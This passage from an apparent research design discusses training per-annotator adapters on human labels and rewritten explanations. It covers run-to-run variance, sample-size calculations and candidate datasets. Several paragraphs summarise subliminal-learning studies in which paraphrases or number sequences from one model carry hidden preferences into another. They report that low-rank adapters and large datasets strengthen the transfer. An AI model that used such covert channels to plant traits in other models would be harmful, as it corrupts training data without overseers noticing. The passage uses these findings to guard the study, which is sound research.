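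Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested paraphrases, which are closer to rewritten rationales. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but under 4 for elephants, wolves and owls.

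The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences criticised dolphins, so a rewriting model may add something of its own even when it preserves an annotator's meaning. A model that tends to call unclear cases neutral could pass this tendency to every adapter, and their verdicts would converge even if it rewrote every reason faithfully. But nobody appears to have tested this for habits of judgment, and an ordinary rewriting model hasn't been instructed to have a preference, as the one in the dolphin experiment was.

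The fine-tuning method affects the risk. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits spread through low-rank adapters, the kind Chen and colleagues trained for each annotator, but not when training could change all the model's weights. An adapter's rank limits how many independent ways it can change each part of the model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks.

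Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the claim about middle ranks. After they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily as rank increased. When trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving model, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model. Their comparison is more convincing because it is better tuned, but in both studies full fine-tuning passed on little at this scale.

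Small datasets offer some protection against this effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained its models on 10,000 examples, while VariErr has only about 480 per annotator. Feng and colleagues found that the effect grows with the number of distinct examples, so it may be slight for a single annotator. They also report that it is weaker when the two models have different base models, which is a good reason to choose a rewriting model from another family.

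Researchers could also measure the rewriting model's influence directly. Two different models would each rewrite all the reasons, and half of each annotator's adapters would train on each set. The rewriter's influence would be how much more often two adapters for the same annotator disagree when different models rewrote their reasons than when the same model did. This measure works like the annotator gap, with rewriters in place of annotators.

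### How large can chance differences be?

Each version gets ten adapters because chance differences between training runs can be large. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports on small language models pretrained ten times at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The runs differed only in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy, but on two sets of science questions, kappa between runs rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5.

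If four answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose different answers on 37.5% of questions. Suppose a study trained one model for each of two annotators, and the models disagreed on 40% of questions. The annotators would account for only 2.5 points of that if chance alone produced 37.5%, but for 35 points if chance produced 5%. With only one model per annotator, we couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

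Adapters for one base model share their pretraining, so they should differ less than these runs did. But fine-tuning also adds chance differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions.

The annotators' labels also differ by chance, for example because of careless mistakes. A test that Chen and colleagues used on the human explanations could help separate chance differences from consistent ones. They kept the four explanations of each item but reassigned them to annotators at random, 5,000 times. The real annotators differed in features such as length and hedging far more than these made-up annotators did.

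Researchers could also train adapters on made-up annotators whose labels conflict as often as the real annotators' labels, but who each follow no consistent rule. Subtracting the annotator gap for the made-up annotators from the gap for the real ones would remove much of the effect of isolated mistakes and one-off readings.

### How many test items?

Fifty test items, the size of VariErr's test set in the competition, are too few. If two models disagree on 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is

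$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.12$$

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 37%. Suppose reasons lower disagreement from 25% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with separate items for each version of the training data, a study needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.80)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

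items per version. Here 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection.

Testing every version on the same items needs fewer, because the difficulty of each item largely cancels out. Suppose that adding reasons ends a disagreement on 10% of items and starts one on another 5%, which gives the same drop of 5 points. The number of items is then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 + 0.05 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 460$$

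These figures apply to a single pair of models and to raw disagreement. A change in the annotator gap depends on four disagreement rates, within and between annotators for each of two versions. If all four were between 20% and 25% and came from separate items, each would need about 2,200 items. Sharing items across the rates and averaging over many adapters both lower that number, though extra adapters can't make up for an unrepresentative set of items.

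Most test items don't need human labels, since the experiment measures whether models agree with each other. Researchers could use thousands of unlabelled sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, plus a few hundred labelled items to check that each adapter follows its own annotator.

The number of annotators is harder to increase. Four annotators form only six pairs, and each person appears in three of them, so one unusual annotator can change half of the comparisons. Testing the adapters on more items would give a more precise answer about these four people but little evidence about anyone else.

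### Which datasets come close?

The experiment needs a dataset in which the same identifiable people judge the same items and explain every decision. Chen and colleagues point out that few public datasets meet these requirements. VariErr does, and Sarumi and colleagues count 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations in it. Its annotators could choose more than one label for an item and explained each choice separately, so researchers would have to decide how to handle multiple labels from the same person.

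In VariErr's second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label. Researchers could use these judgments to make the test with borrowed reasons more informative, by borrowing only reasons that A accepted for A's models, or only reasons that A rejected. If A's verdicts depend on A's own reasons, rejected reasons should change the models more than accepted ones.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the second round to assess how consistent annotators are. But in that round the annotators judged explanations already attached to labels instead of labelling the items again, so the data don't directly show how often someone would repeat their own verdict.

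R2, the paraphrase dataset, also qualifies. Its 11-point scale makes exact matches rare, so Chen and colleagues paired responses whose scores were within one point. Borrowed reasons would need a similar rule. Reasons may also add little on R2, because the scores alone show a lot about how its annotators differ.

LiveNLI is too small for this experiment. Even the four annotators with the most overlap share only 115 items, which is very little for both training adapters and testing them on labelled data.

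Because every version uses the same labels, the experiment would measure the effect of training on reasons but not the effect of asking annotators to give reasons. To study both, researchers could have each annotator label half of the items before learning that they would be asked for explanations.

A better dataset could be annotated for about $6,000, at the $0.60 an item that Jiang and colleagues paid for LiveNLI. Twenty people would each label and explain the same 500 items, giving 10,000 explanations and 190 pairs of annotators. Having everyone repeat 100 of the items a few months later would add $1,200 and show how often people disagree with their own earlier labels.
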